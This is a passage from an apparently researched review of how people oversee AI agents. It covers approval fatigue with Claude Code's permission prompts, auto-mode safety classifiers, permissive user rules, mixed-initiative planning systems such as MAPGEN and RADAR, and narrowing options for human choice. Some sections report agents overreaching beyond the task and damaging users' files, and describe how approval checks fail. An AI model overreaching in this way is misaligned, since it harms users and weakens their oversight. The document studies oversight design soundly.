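Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that careless approval is common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts asking permission for an action. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work without knowing which behaviour the experiment measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

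Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that it let through. Combining the two would have stopped at most 943 commands, so these testers could have added almost nothing to the classifier.

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. The testers also weren't risking projects of their own. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, the refusal rate of 13.6% could rise a lot after correcting for these problems and still be low.

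This decline in attention, known as approval fatigue, also reduces how much an agent can learn from a user's approval. Suppose 20% of the assistant's proposed changes are mistakes, and the user approves every good one. If the user catches 90% of the mistakes, an approved change has a 2.4% chance of being wrong. If they catch only 13.6%, the chance is 17.8%, barely below the original 20%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests estimating how reliable a particular person's approval is by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. A competence-aware assistant could then give less weight to approvals from a user who had missed most of the planted errors.

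Users may also be unable to judge a prompt even when they read it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. Because the analysis includes only cases of damage, it doesn't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

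Asking about more actions can therefore make an agent less safe. Suppose the assistant makes 100 changes a week, five of them harmful, and the 20 that look riskiest include four of those five. If it asks only about these 20, the user might read carefully enough to catch three of the four harmful ones. If it asks about all 100, the user might catch only one of the five. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model, in which each question tires the reviewer and the safest policy is to ask about only some of the risky actions. The reviewer in that model is simulated, and real people probably tire at very different rates.

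An agent could also consider the user's attention when deciding what to do with an answer. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) describes a model in which what happens to a proposed action depends on the person's available attention, and low attention can trigger a fallback. The calendar assistant might save its question about the client until the user's phone call ends. But the model requires the agent to observe attention, and the programming studies described earlier showed how easily an agent can misread a pause.

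### Supervising without approving

People who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from checking each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

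That is plausible, but an agent that runs without approvals also gives its user more to interrupt. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who have used the product 750 times may also differ from those who gave up after ten. The figures show that many experienced users were not simply ignoring the agent, but they don't measure how many serious mistakes those users caught.

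A scale of user roles can describe this kind of supervision better than one that lists only what the computer does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five roles, here applied to the calendar:

| User's role | How the user and the assistant would plan the week |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans; the assistant helps on request, and its own suggestions need approval |
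| Collaborator | Both plan and make changes, and the user can take over at any time |
| Consultant | The assistant plans and asks for preferences; the user comments but does not edit |
| Approver | The assistant acts, and turns to the user only when stuck or when an action needs approval |
| Observer | The assistant does everything; the user can watch it or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues' scale describes a working relationship, rather than the single decision that Sheridan and Verplank's describes. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable assistant could still leave the planning to its user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists their scale alongside others based on the AI's role or its performance at tasks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale for deciding how strictly an organisation should control its agents.

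Some users do not fit neatly into one of the five roles. Someone who lets Claude Code run without approvals but interrupts to correct it does more than an observer, who can only switch the agent off, and approves less than an approver. One person may also have different roles for different tasks, such as approver for client meetings and observer for dental check-ups. Because the roles describe what a user can do, an approver who reads none of the agent's requests has the same place on the scale as one who reads them all. Feng and colleagues recognise this last problem but leave open how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping".

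### Choosing between rules and calculation

The main advantage of a rule is that the user knows in advance what the agent will do. If the user has forbidden the agent to cancel client meetings, they don't need to trust its estimate of how much a client matters. The user can also set a rule to reserve a decision they want to make personally.

But users can't foresee every case. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that several practitioners had seen agents do more than expected while staying within the permitted workspace. Harmless steps can also cause harm in combination. A user might let the assistant read private notes and send routine emails without realising that it could then send the notes to a client. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. Backward-spreading prohibitions deal with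 this in principle, but only if the user has forbidden the final result and the agent can predict which steps lead to it.

People also tend to write permissive rules. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing any command to run without a prompt. Another 43% had written one allowing programs such as Python, which in practice can do almost anything. Many of these users were probably trying to stop the prompts, so fatigue can weaken rules as well as approvals.

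*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote a policy in advance with people who judged each action separately. Overreach meant actions that went beyond what the task needed. In the initial sample of 94, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less of it than separate judgments did (95% confidence interval 10 to 40), and 19 points less than an automatic mode. Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, but the result was similar after the researchers recruited more. The people who judged each action still approved 40% of the overreaching ones, but they did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they faced far fewer prompts.

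This is fairly strong evidence against relying on users' rules alone, at least when people write them once and can't revise them after seeing what the agent does. Calculation copes better with cases nobody foresaw, but it can go badly wrong if the agent misjudges the stakes or learns from careless approvals. The two work better together. Friday's planning algorithm looked for the best strategy among those that obeyed the user's rules. Claude Code's auto mode likewise applies users' rules before its classifier, but sets aside rules so broad that they would let almost anything through. For the calendar, the user might forbid a few things, such as cancelling a client meeting or sharing medical information, and leave the assistant to work out when to ask about the rest.

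The assistant could also ask about larger decisions. Claude Code users approved almost every individual action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands. But a plan also shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a line of code often doesn't, and the user sees it while it is still easy to change course.

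## Building a plan together in steps

If a user rejects an assistant's finished plan, both may have to start again, even when only one part was wrong. In mixed-initiative planning, the person and the program each propose and change parts of the same plan, so they can correct a mistake early and keep the rest. NASA used this approach to plan the daily work of Spirit and Opportunity, two rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004.

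The program was called MAPGEN. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by its developers Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes how staff on Earth used it. The team had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, decide what a rover should do the next day and prepare its commands. Scientists asked for more observations than the rover had the energy or time to make, so that none of its capacity would be wasted. An operator then used MAPGEN to fit as many of these requests as possible into a plan that obeyed the safety rules.

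### Three degrees of automation

The operator could ask MAPGEN for three amounts of help:

- Plan everything: MAPGEN searched for a plan that included as many of the requested observations as possible.
- Plan selected goals: the operator chose some requests, and MAPGEN added them to the existing plan, along with any supporting activities they needed.
- Place one activity: the operator chose an activity and a rough time, and MAPGEN looked for a valid plan with the activity as close to that time as possible.

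Planning everything automatically gave near-optimal plans, judged by the number of observations, but operators rarely used this option. One reason was that they had to present the plan at a meeting, where scientists and engineers criticised it before approving it. An operator had to understand the plan well enough to defend it and sign it off, which was hard because the automatic plans had no intuitive structure.

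The automatic plans also did not reflect preferences that nobody had encoded. Scientists cared about when each observation took place and which ones they would least mind losing. Engineers cared about how energy use varied over the day and how hard it would be to turn the plan into commands. A calendar assistant could similarly find room for every appointment and still produce a schedule that the user disliked and couldn't explain to the colleagues whose meetings it had moved.

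Operators more often added selected goals a few at a time. The result was much the same as planning everything at once, but they could understand and adjust each addition. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which was useful because they had a deadline every day. The developers observed this without a controlled comparison, but the operators were planning a real mission and could have generated the whole plan by pressing a button.

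### Keeping the user's draft

While the operator edited, MAPGEN enforced the constraints in the background. Suppose a rover has to take three images of the atmosphere between 10:00 and 15:00, in order and at least 30 minutes apart. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are their times, the constraints are:

*x*₁ ≥ 10:00, *x*₂ − *x*₁ ≥ 30 minutes, *x*₃ − *x*₂ ≥ 30 minutes, *x*₃ ≤ 15:00

Working forward from 10:00 gives the earliest possible time for each image, and working backward from 15:00 gives the latest. The first image can be at any time from 10:00 to 14:00, the second from 10:30 to 14:30, and the third from 11:00 to 15:00. A computer can find such ranges quickly even for a large plan.

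Suppose the draft has the images at 11:00, 12:00 and 13:00, and the operator drags the first to 12:15. MAPGEN would then move the second to 12:45 and the third to 13:15, the smallest changes that restore the gaps. It would not let the operator drag the first image past 14:00, because no valid plan puts it later than that.

Some rules forbid two activities from overlapping but leave their order open. For example, the rover's arm may not move during a drive. MAPGEN had to choose an order, and an ordinary move preserved it. If the arm work ran from 10:00 to 11:00 and the drive from 11:00 to 12:00, dragging the arm work to 11:30 would push the start of the drive to 12:30. An operator who wanted the drive first could use a "super-move", which suspended the program's own ordering choices until the operator had put the activity in its new place.

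MAPGEN stayed close to the draft by comparing possible plans with a reference schedule, which it updated after every change. This schedule did not have to obey the constraints, so an operator could sketch a rough plan and have MAPGEN repair it. The method also preserved some of the operator's preferences without encoding them. If an operator had put an image near noon because the light was better, MAPGEN would tend to keep it there, even though it had no information about the light.

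But MAPGEN gave operators no direct way to express a preference. They could require three images to be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but they couldn't ask for them to be as far apart as possible. They also wanted to protect parts of the plan from automatic changes, and sometimes to break a rule temporarily while they worked, but MAPGEN didn't allow either.

According to Bresina and colleagues, the clearest lesson was that MAPGEN needed to give better explanations, especially when it couldn't do what the operator asked. It could list a set of constraints that were impossible to satisfy together, but during planning this list might run to hundreds of items, and only the developers used it as an explanation. They later found ways to cut such lists to about a tenth of their length, but that could still leave dozens of items for someone with little time to read them.

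### A plan that stays with the person

In RADAR, a system built by researchers at Arizona State University, a person makes the plan while the program checks and supports it. In *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning*, Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues (2016) give two reasons for leaving the planning to the person. A program's model of the world is usually incomplete, so its plans may fail, and the person may be held responsible when they do.

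In one example, a commander uses RADAR to plan the response to a fire. RADAR looks for landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point. For a small fire, every plan needs either small or big fire engines, so RADAR displays this requirement as soon as the commander selects the task. If the commander tries to send big engines and too few are available, RADAR blocks the action until the commander requests more. A big fire requires big engines, and RADAR also warns that there are too few rescuers.

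A landmark narrows the set of possible plans without choosing one. A calendar assistant could likewise warn the user that any version of next month's trip requires a new passport by Wednesday, and let the user choose the flights and hotels.

The first evaluation was a survey of seven people. All seven thought the alerts were relevant, six felt in control of the planning, and average satisfaction was 7.14 out of 10. They split four to three over whether an alert should stop a plan from going out or only warn the person. With seven people and no comparison group, the survey can't show whether RADAR leads to better or faster plans.

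Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020) ran a later, more informative test, reported in *RADAR*. They could not easily recruit fire chiefs, so they built a similar program, iPass, for planning a graduate degree. They asked 56 students to make two plans each, choosing courses, a specialisation and a supervising committee. One group could only check whether a finished plan was valid. A second could also ask what was wrong with a plan, a third could also ask for suggested actions, and a fourth could do both.

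Only the group with both kinds of help was significantly faster than the group with neither. Each group had just 13 to 15 students, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from one kind of help alone. Students with access to suggestions asked for them about four times per plan, then deleted many of the suggested actions. Grover and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions didn't fit the students' preferences, the same weakness that put operators off MAPGEN's full plans. Even so, half the students in the two groups with suggestions were happy with their final plan, a larger share than in the other groups, which suggests that a poor draft can still be a useful place to start.

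### Explaining where two models differ

A suggestion may look wrong because the person and the program have different models of the task. In RADAR, a model lists what each action requires and what it changes. Explaining a plan therefore means finding the differences that matter and telling the person about them. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, compare this to a doctor explaining a diagnosis differently to a patient and to colleagues.

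Suppose the assistant suggests seeing the client on Wednesday. The user thinks Friday would be best, then Wednesday, then Thursday. The assistant has four facts that the user lacks: the office is closed on Friday, the client is away on Thursday, Wednesday's only free room is across town, and the lift will be out of order on Monday. Grover and colleagues describe four kinds of explanation, which would work as follows:

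| Kind of explanation | What the assistant would tell the user |
|---|---|
| Every difference | All four facts |
| Differences about actions in the plan | Wednesday's room is across town |
| Smallest sufficient set | The office is closed on Friday |
| Smallest set that stays sufficient | The office is closed on Friday, and the client is away on Thursday |

The third kind of explanation is enough to make Wednesday look best for now. But if the user later hears about the room across town, Thursday may look better, and the explanation would no longer work. The fourth kind prevents this by also ruling out Thursday. The second kind is quick to compute, but here it gives the user no reason to abandon Friday.

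In mathematical terms, let *M* be the person's model, *E* a set of corrections to it, and *C*(π, *M* + *E*) the cost of a plan π in the corrected model. The third kind of explanation is the smallest *E* for which the program's plan π* costs no more than any other:

*C*(π*, *M* + *E*) ≤ *C*(π, *M* + *E*) for every plan π

RADAR uses this kind, and lets the person reject any mistaken correction. In one example, RADAR's model requires the commander to alert a fire chief before sending either rescuers or big engines. The commander accepts this rule for rescuers but not for big engines, and RADAR makes a new plan using the revised rules, so the exchange can correct the program's model as well as the person's.

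Students using iPass hardly ever asked for explanations. They asked an average of 0.14 times in the group with suggestions alone and 0.91 times in the group with both kinds of help. However, iPass used the quicker second kind of explanation and assumed that students knew none of the degree rules, so its explanations probably contained much that they already knew. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would use shorter explanations that fitted their knowledge.

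#### "Why not my plan?"

People often want to know why the program did not choose a particular alternative. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR-X*, extended RADAR to answer this question. The person enters some actions they expected, and the program looks for the smallest *E* that makes every plan containing those actions impossible. An impossible plan has infinite cost, so the condition is:

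*C*(π′, *M* + *E*) = ∞ for every plan π′ that contains the person's actions in the given order

For example, a fire chief asks why the plan doesn't send small engines, then big engines, then post on social media, then address the press. In the program's model, sending small engines rules out sending big ones, and posting on social media rules out a separate press statement because journalists will pick up the post. Either conflict makes the proposal impossible, so RADAR-X gives only the one about social media. This keeps the explanation short, but if the chief responded by dropping only the press statement, the plan would still be impossible.

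RADAR-X therefore also treats the proposal as evidence of what the person wants, and can revise its plan in three ways. It can keep as many of the proposed actions as possible, here two of the four, though these may not be the two the chief cares about most. It can ask the chief to choose between small and big engines, and then between social media and the press. Or it can list the four workable combinations and let the chief pick one. The last two methods took about 30 seconds in this example, but both search subsets of the proposed actions. Four actions have 16 subsets and ten have 1,024, so a longer proposal could take much longer.

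Valmeekam and colleagues tested the explanations on 35 students, using a delivery problem in which the program's plan looked invalid because the researchers had withheld two facts. Of the 32 students who asked for an explanation, 20 asked why the program had chosen its plan and 12 asked why it had not chosen their own. Among students who received the two facts one at a time, 83% accepted the program's plan, compared with 42% of those who received both together.

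Breaking an explanation into parts may help people take it in, but the students chose which question to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Accepting a plan is also weak evidence of understanding it. RADAR-X also needs the person's model in advance. A calendar assistant would have to guess what the user already knows, and if it guessed wrong, its explanation could leave out the one fact they need.

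### Planning with language models

Language models can draft a plan from an ordinary request, without a formal model of the task. But MAPGEN could check every change against the constraints because it had such a model. Without one, the person has to do more of the checking.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied how people correct such plans. The study's program, AMBIPOM, shows a plan as a diagram. Each box is a step for an agent that specialises in code, mathematics, web search or common sense, and arrows show which steps need the results of others. One task was to find the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players who had won the same award in different years.

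Thirteen people from one industrial research laboratory each corrected eight plans, some with planted errors, and then ran them to get an answer. For four of the plans, they could edit steps by hand or ask the model to revise the whole plan. For the other four, they could also ask it to revise only selected steps, or to merge or split steps. About half the participants started with each set of tools.

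| | Basic tools | Richer tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37 of 52 | 33 of 52 |
| Essential steps in the plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Average number of editing actions | 30 | 45 |
| Mental effort of direct editing, out of 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The richer tools made editing feel easier but did not improve the plans. A difference of four answers among 13 people is too small to show that the tools did harm. He and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is checking a change and fitting it into the rest of the plan, and that tools for faster editing don't address it.

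People usually asked the model for a broad change, repaired the details by hand and ran the plan again. They considered a request to revise the whole plan easy but risky, like "rolling a dice". They examined intermediate results carefully at first, but later tended to accept anything that looked plausible. Taking part in making the plan did not prevent the decline in attention that other researchers have found with approval prompts.

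He and colleagues also tested the model's revisions without human participants, using 1,150 plans that they had deliberately broken. When the model revised only selected steps, the other steps stayed the same, but the resulting plan often didn't work. On mathematics problems, revising the whole plan led to the right answer in 84% of cases. Revising selected steps did so in 55% of cases when the model saw only those steps, and in 66% when it saw the whole plan. The gap was especially wide when the plan lacked a step. Revising the whole plan then succeeded in 86% of cases, compared with 13% for revising selected steps when the model saw only those steps and 38% when it saw the whole plan.

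MAPGEN also tried to preserve the existing plan, but it adjusted other activities when a change required it. A language model that rearranges Thursday without information about Wednesday could easily schedule a meeting the user has had no time to prepare for. The experiments used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a tired user might still miss the ones that remained. The study didn't test either people or the model working alone, so it doesn't show whether planning together produced complementarity.

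### Why autonomy is not a single dial

Advocates of an approach called coactive design think designers should start from how the person and the agent depend on each other. That means working out what each needs to know about the other's work, and how each can predict and influence what the other will do. MAPGEN's three commands might suggest a scale from manual to automatic, but these advocates argue that moving an agent toward the automatic end gives it more to do without making it easier to work with.

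RADAR's autonomy is hard to describe with a single level. Grover and colleagues put it at level 7 of the ten-level scale for gathering information, at levels 3 and 4 for choosing actions, and at level 1 for carrying them out. Even these separate ratings don't describe how well the commander can follow what RADAR is doing.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested the objection with a computer game. A person and a software agent collected coloured blocks from nine rooms and delivered them in a set order. Neither could see the other, and each could see only the blocks in its own room. The agent made no mistakes in its own tasks, but it told the person only when it had finished one. Each of the 24 participants played at four levels of autonomy:

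1. The person directed each small action, such as going to a room or picking up a block.
2. The person gave broader commands, such as going to a room and entering it.
3. The person told the agent to find or deliver a colour, and the agent chose where to search.
4. The person told the agent to achieve the goal, and the agent chose everything else.

As the agent's autonomy increased, people gave it fewer commands and found it less demanding to manage, but they found it harder to tell what it was doing or would do next. At the highest level, the person and the agent more often carried blocks of the same colour, which wasted effort, and the agent far more often blocked the person from entering rooms. Teams lost ten blocks, five of them at the highest level. Participants preferred level 3. Fifteen of the 24 thought their team performed best there, while only four chose level 4.

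The evidence that high autonomy slowed the teams down is much weaker. Teams took longer on average at level 4 than at level 3, but the differences between levels were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that 83% of participants were fastest at one of the three lower levels, but 75% would be expected if the level made no difference. The experiment supports the claim that more autonomy can make coordination worse when the agent shares little information. It can't show that sharing more would have solved the problem, because no version of the agent shared more.

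More recent research has varied the agent's level of autonomy during the task. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), 50 people played a game in which they and an agent sorted deliveries in an office. Only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could pick up labels, so they had to cooperate. Four groups worked with an agent at a fixed level of autonomy, from none to high. The fifth group's agent changed its level according to hand-written rules. For example, it fetched a label if it was confident which colour the person needed, and asked if it was not.

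Teams with the adaptive agent had the highest average score, 220, compared with 211 for high autonomy and between 197 and 206 for the other three. With ten people in each group, none of these differences was statistically significant. However, the adaptive and high-autonomy agents helped teams accept significantly more deliveries than the other agents, mostly because they could answer the doorbell without waiting for an instruction. People also gave the adaptive agent the highest rating for intelligence, although only its lead over the agent with no autonomy was significant.

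Communication caused much of the friction. The low-autonomy agent asked what to do 2,181 times. People responded to only 27% of these questions and were often too busy to notice the others. They also disliked suggestions that they change what they were doing. One person, already on their way to answer the door, was irritated when the agent asked them to do it. The agent had chosen a reasonable level of autonomy for that moment but misjudged what the person was about to do.

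## Narrowing the options and leaving the choice to the person

When an agent suggests a single action, the person still has to judge whether to follow it, and people tend to do this badly when the agent is better at the task than they are. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the need for that judgement. Their agent removes the options it rates as poor, and the person must choose from the rest, called the action set. This is level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with a new method for deciding how many options to leave.

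### How the agent narrows the options

The agent scores every available action by how well it expects things to turn out, then rescales the scores so that they run from 0 to 1. It always keeps the best action, and it keeps any other action *a* for which

*q*(*a*) + *W* ≥ *q*(best) − ε

Here *q* is the rescaled score, ε (epsilon) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much choice remains, and *W* is a small random boost. Without the boost, an action stays if its score is within ε of the best one. Suppose the calendar assistant has five options for the client meeting:

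| Option | Score | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday morning | 1 | kept | kept | kept |
| Wednesday afternoon | 0.95 | kept | kept | kept |
| Thursday | 0.8 | removed | kept | kept |
| Monday | 0.4 | removed | removed | kept |
| Cancel | 0 | removed | removed | kept |

At ε = 0, only Wednesday morning would remain, so the assistant would in effect decide alone, while at ε = 1 the user would. In between, the user gets more choice when several options score almost equally well and less when one is far ahead.

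If the agent repeats the rescaling for each decision, a terrible option that nobody would pick can affect which of the others the user sees. Suppose three options have original values of 10, 5 and −90. Their rescaled scores are 1, 0.95 and 0, so the first two survive at ε = 0.1. Without the third option, the same two would score 1 and 0, and only the first would survive, leaving the user no choice.

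Every action except the best gets the same boost *W*, and the best gets none. *W* is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, so it is usually below 0.02. Without the boost, the agent would always remove an option with a score of 0.895 when ε was below 0.105 and always keep it otherwise. With the boost, the option's chance of staying is 1% at ε = 0.08, 13% at 0.09, 62% at 0.10 and 100% at 0.105. A small change in ε therefore makes only a small change to what people see, which helps in the search for the best value of ε.

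### Searching for the best ε

If ε is too small, the person can't correct the agent's mistakes. If it is too large, the agent can't prevent the person's. The best value depends on how people choose from the sets they get, so a designer has to try different values on people. Straitouri and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, a name that comes from slot machines. A gambler wants to find the machine that pays best without wasting too much money on the others. Here each value of ε is a machine, and one play means that someone completes the whole task with that value. The algorithm works as follows:

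1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and have people do the task with ε at the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75.
2. Calculate the average reward at each midpoint.
3. Discard any interval whose midpoint did much worse than the best one.
4. Cut the remaining intervals in half and test the new midpoints, with more plays for each. In the study's settings, each midpoint gets 4 plays in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third.
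5. When the budget of plays runs out, choose the midpoint with the highest average.

Discarding a whole interval after testing one value in it makes sense only if the reward changes smoothly with ε. Otherwise, an excellent value could lie between two poor ones. Suppose the reward can change by at most *L* points per unit of ε. In an interval of length *l*, no value can then beat the midpoint by more than *L* × *l*/2, because none is more than *l*/2 away from it. The algorithm discards an interval if its midpoint trails the best by more than (2 + *L*/2) × *l*, where the extra 2*l* allows for chance variation in the averages. The study used *L* = 150. In the third round, when each interval has length 1/8, the permitted gap is 77/8, or about 9.6 points. If the best midpoint averaged 70 points and another averaged 55, the algorithm would discard the second interval.

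Straitouri and colleagues prove that the random boost makes the reward smooth in this sense, but the limit they prove is too loose to be useful in their own experiment. It is

*L* = 2√2 / (σ√π) × *r* / (1 − γ)²

where σ is the standard deviation behind the boost, *r* is the largest possible reward in one step, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards slightly less weight. With the study's values of σ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, *L* is about 1.6 million times *r*, in a game where the final score can't exceed 100. The figure of 150 was therefore a working assumption, and the case for the algorithm rests on how well it does in practice.

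In a simulation that drew on results from the wildfire game described below, it found a better ε than a search that divided the same number of plays evenly among 100 values. However, the run that Straitouri and colleagues show in detail was allowed 30,000 plays, almost twice the number of games people had played, so it must have used some results more than once. A calendar user could never supply thousands of weeks of results. The designer would have to combine results from many users, and the resulting ε might suit few of them.

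### The wildfire game

In the game, a fire spreads across a ten-by-ten grid of forest tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the other burning tiles to their healthy neighbours. Tiles with more trees catch fire more easily. A tile burns for three steps unless the player puts it out, and the score is the number of tiles still healthy when the fire is over. The agent was a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games. It faded out the burning tiles it had rejected, which players could still see but not select.

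Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people, who played ten games each, with different values of ε. Results were best when ε was between about 0.08 and 0.12. The reward was then 29.65% better than when people played alone and 2.31% better than when the agent played alone, and both differences were statistically significant.

The reward was roughly minus the number of tiles that caught fire, so these percentages appear to describe reductions in losses. If people playing alone lost 40 tiles on average (an invented figure), people with the agent's help would lose about 28.1 and the agent alone about 28.8. Most of the benefit came from preventing people's mistakes, and the person added less than one tile per game to what the agent could save alone. The assisted players' lead over the agent may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers chose the best ε using the same games they used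 to measure that lead.

Even a small lead is notable, since pairs in earlier experiments usually did worse than the agent alone when the agent was the stronger of the two. The method partly explains the lead. Setting ε = 1 leaves everything to the person and ε = 0 leaves almost everything to the agent, so the best value of ε should do at least about as well on average as either alone. This depends on finding that value, and on people and tasks staying much as they were during the search.

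The evidence comes from one simple game with a clear score. A calendar has no equivalent of healthy tiles, so the designer would need some other measure of a good week, such as users' ratings. The method also requires a list of separate actions, so it can't yet handle a continuous choice such as how hard to brake. And it uses the same ε throughout, although a person might deserve more choice in some situations than in others. Straitouri and colleagues suggest varying ε with the situation.

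### What the person knows and what the agent removes

Straitouri and colleagues motivate the method with cases in which the person has information the agent lacks, such as what a doctor learns by talking to a patient. In the wildfire game, however, the players saw the same game state that the agent received as input. The gain over the agent therefore probably came from the players and the agent making different errors, not from private information. The agent may have been good at rejecting bad tiles but unreliable at ranking the top few, so players could sometimes improve on its ranking.

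A calendar user often does have private information, which could make the gain larger but also make the method more dangerous, because an agent that lacks an important fact may remove the right option. Suppose the client has told the user by phone that they are leaving on Wednesday for a month. The assistant doesn't have this information, so it scores the options as in the table above. At ε = 0.1, it offers only two times, both on Wednesday, so the user can't choose Monday, the only day that would work.

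Letting people choose a removed option when they disagree with the system can make their decisions worse. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 judgements about what distorted pictures showed. The system narrowed 16 possible answers using conformal prediction, the method described earlier for robots that ask for help. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the image classifier 84.8%. In the strict version people had to choose from the narrowed list, while in the lenient version they could also choose "Other" and give a different answer. People did better with the strict version at every competitive setting.

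*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) examines the errors people made in the lenient version. They sometimes found the right answer when it was missing from the list, but more often they failed to choose it when it was there. This is a good reason to prefer the strict version for recognising pictures, where people had no facts that the classifier lacked. It is a much weaker reason to stop a user from choosing Monday after a phone call from the client, because the call may have given the user information that the agent lacks.

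The strict version can also improve the average while making some decisions worse. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) says that a system causes counterfactual harm when someone would have been right alone but is wrong with its help. Suppose the calendar user would get 70 of 100 decisions right alone. The assistant removes the right option in five cases, including three that the user would have got right. Having fewer options helps the user get 82 of the other 95 right. The total rises from 70 to 82, but the assistant has caused three mistakes.

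To limit this harm, a designer can collect decisions that people made alone and check how often a given cut to the list of options would have removed an answer they got right. With 99 past decisions and a harm limit of 5%, the designer may use any cut that would have removed such an answer at most four times. The calculation assumes that someone who can find the right answer in a long list can also find it in a shorter one. In tests on the distorted pictures, every degree of narrowing caused some harm, and the most accurate settings caused harm above a 1% limit. The method treats all mistakes as equally bad.

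### What people lose when options disappear

The wildfire study measured how well people played but not how they felt about the restriction. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) measured both in an experiment with 274 people. Each person watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into a problem such as strong wind or a low battery. After each one, they had seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen always showed six actions, of which one, two, four or all six were selectable, depending on the group. The selectable actions always included the one that would save the drone, except in the last video, where every action led to a crash.

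People with one selectable action were faster and more accurate than the other groups, as expected when the only available answer is correct. They also felt less autonomous than every other group, and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six options did. The difference in felt autonomy grew with time. On a scale from 1 to 7, people with six options rated their autonomy about 0.45 points higher than people with one after the first video, and about 0.88 points higher after the ninth. Faas and colleagues found no effect on motivation, but people spent only about ten minutes making decisions with the system, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who do this every day at work.

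The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, speed or felt autonomy. This suggests that an agent using action sets can remove many poor options without much effect on how people feel, as long as some choice remains. However, the action-set formula often leaves only one option, and the bandit algorithm will choose a low ε whenever that improves the score. A designer could require at least two options, or include felt autonomy in the reward.

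Requiring an assistant to offer two options may not help much if neither matters to the user. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit their result by offering pseudo-choices, which make people feel autonomous without giving them real influence. An assistant that offered 10:00 and 10:15 on Wednesday would meet the requirement without helping a user who needs Monday.

Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions, with accuracy about five percentage points higher for each additional point of felt autonomy. Autonomy might help people decide well, but the effect could easily run the other way, because people learned after every choice whether they had saved the drone, and those who had just saved it probably felt more in control.

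### Increasing the person's influence

Action sets improve results by reducing what a person can do. Another line of research tries to train assistants that increase it. Its central measure is empowerment, the extent to which a person's actions influence what happens next. In mathematical terms, empowerment is the mutual information between the person's action *A* and the future state *S*:

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

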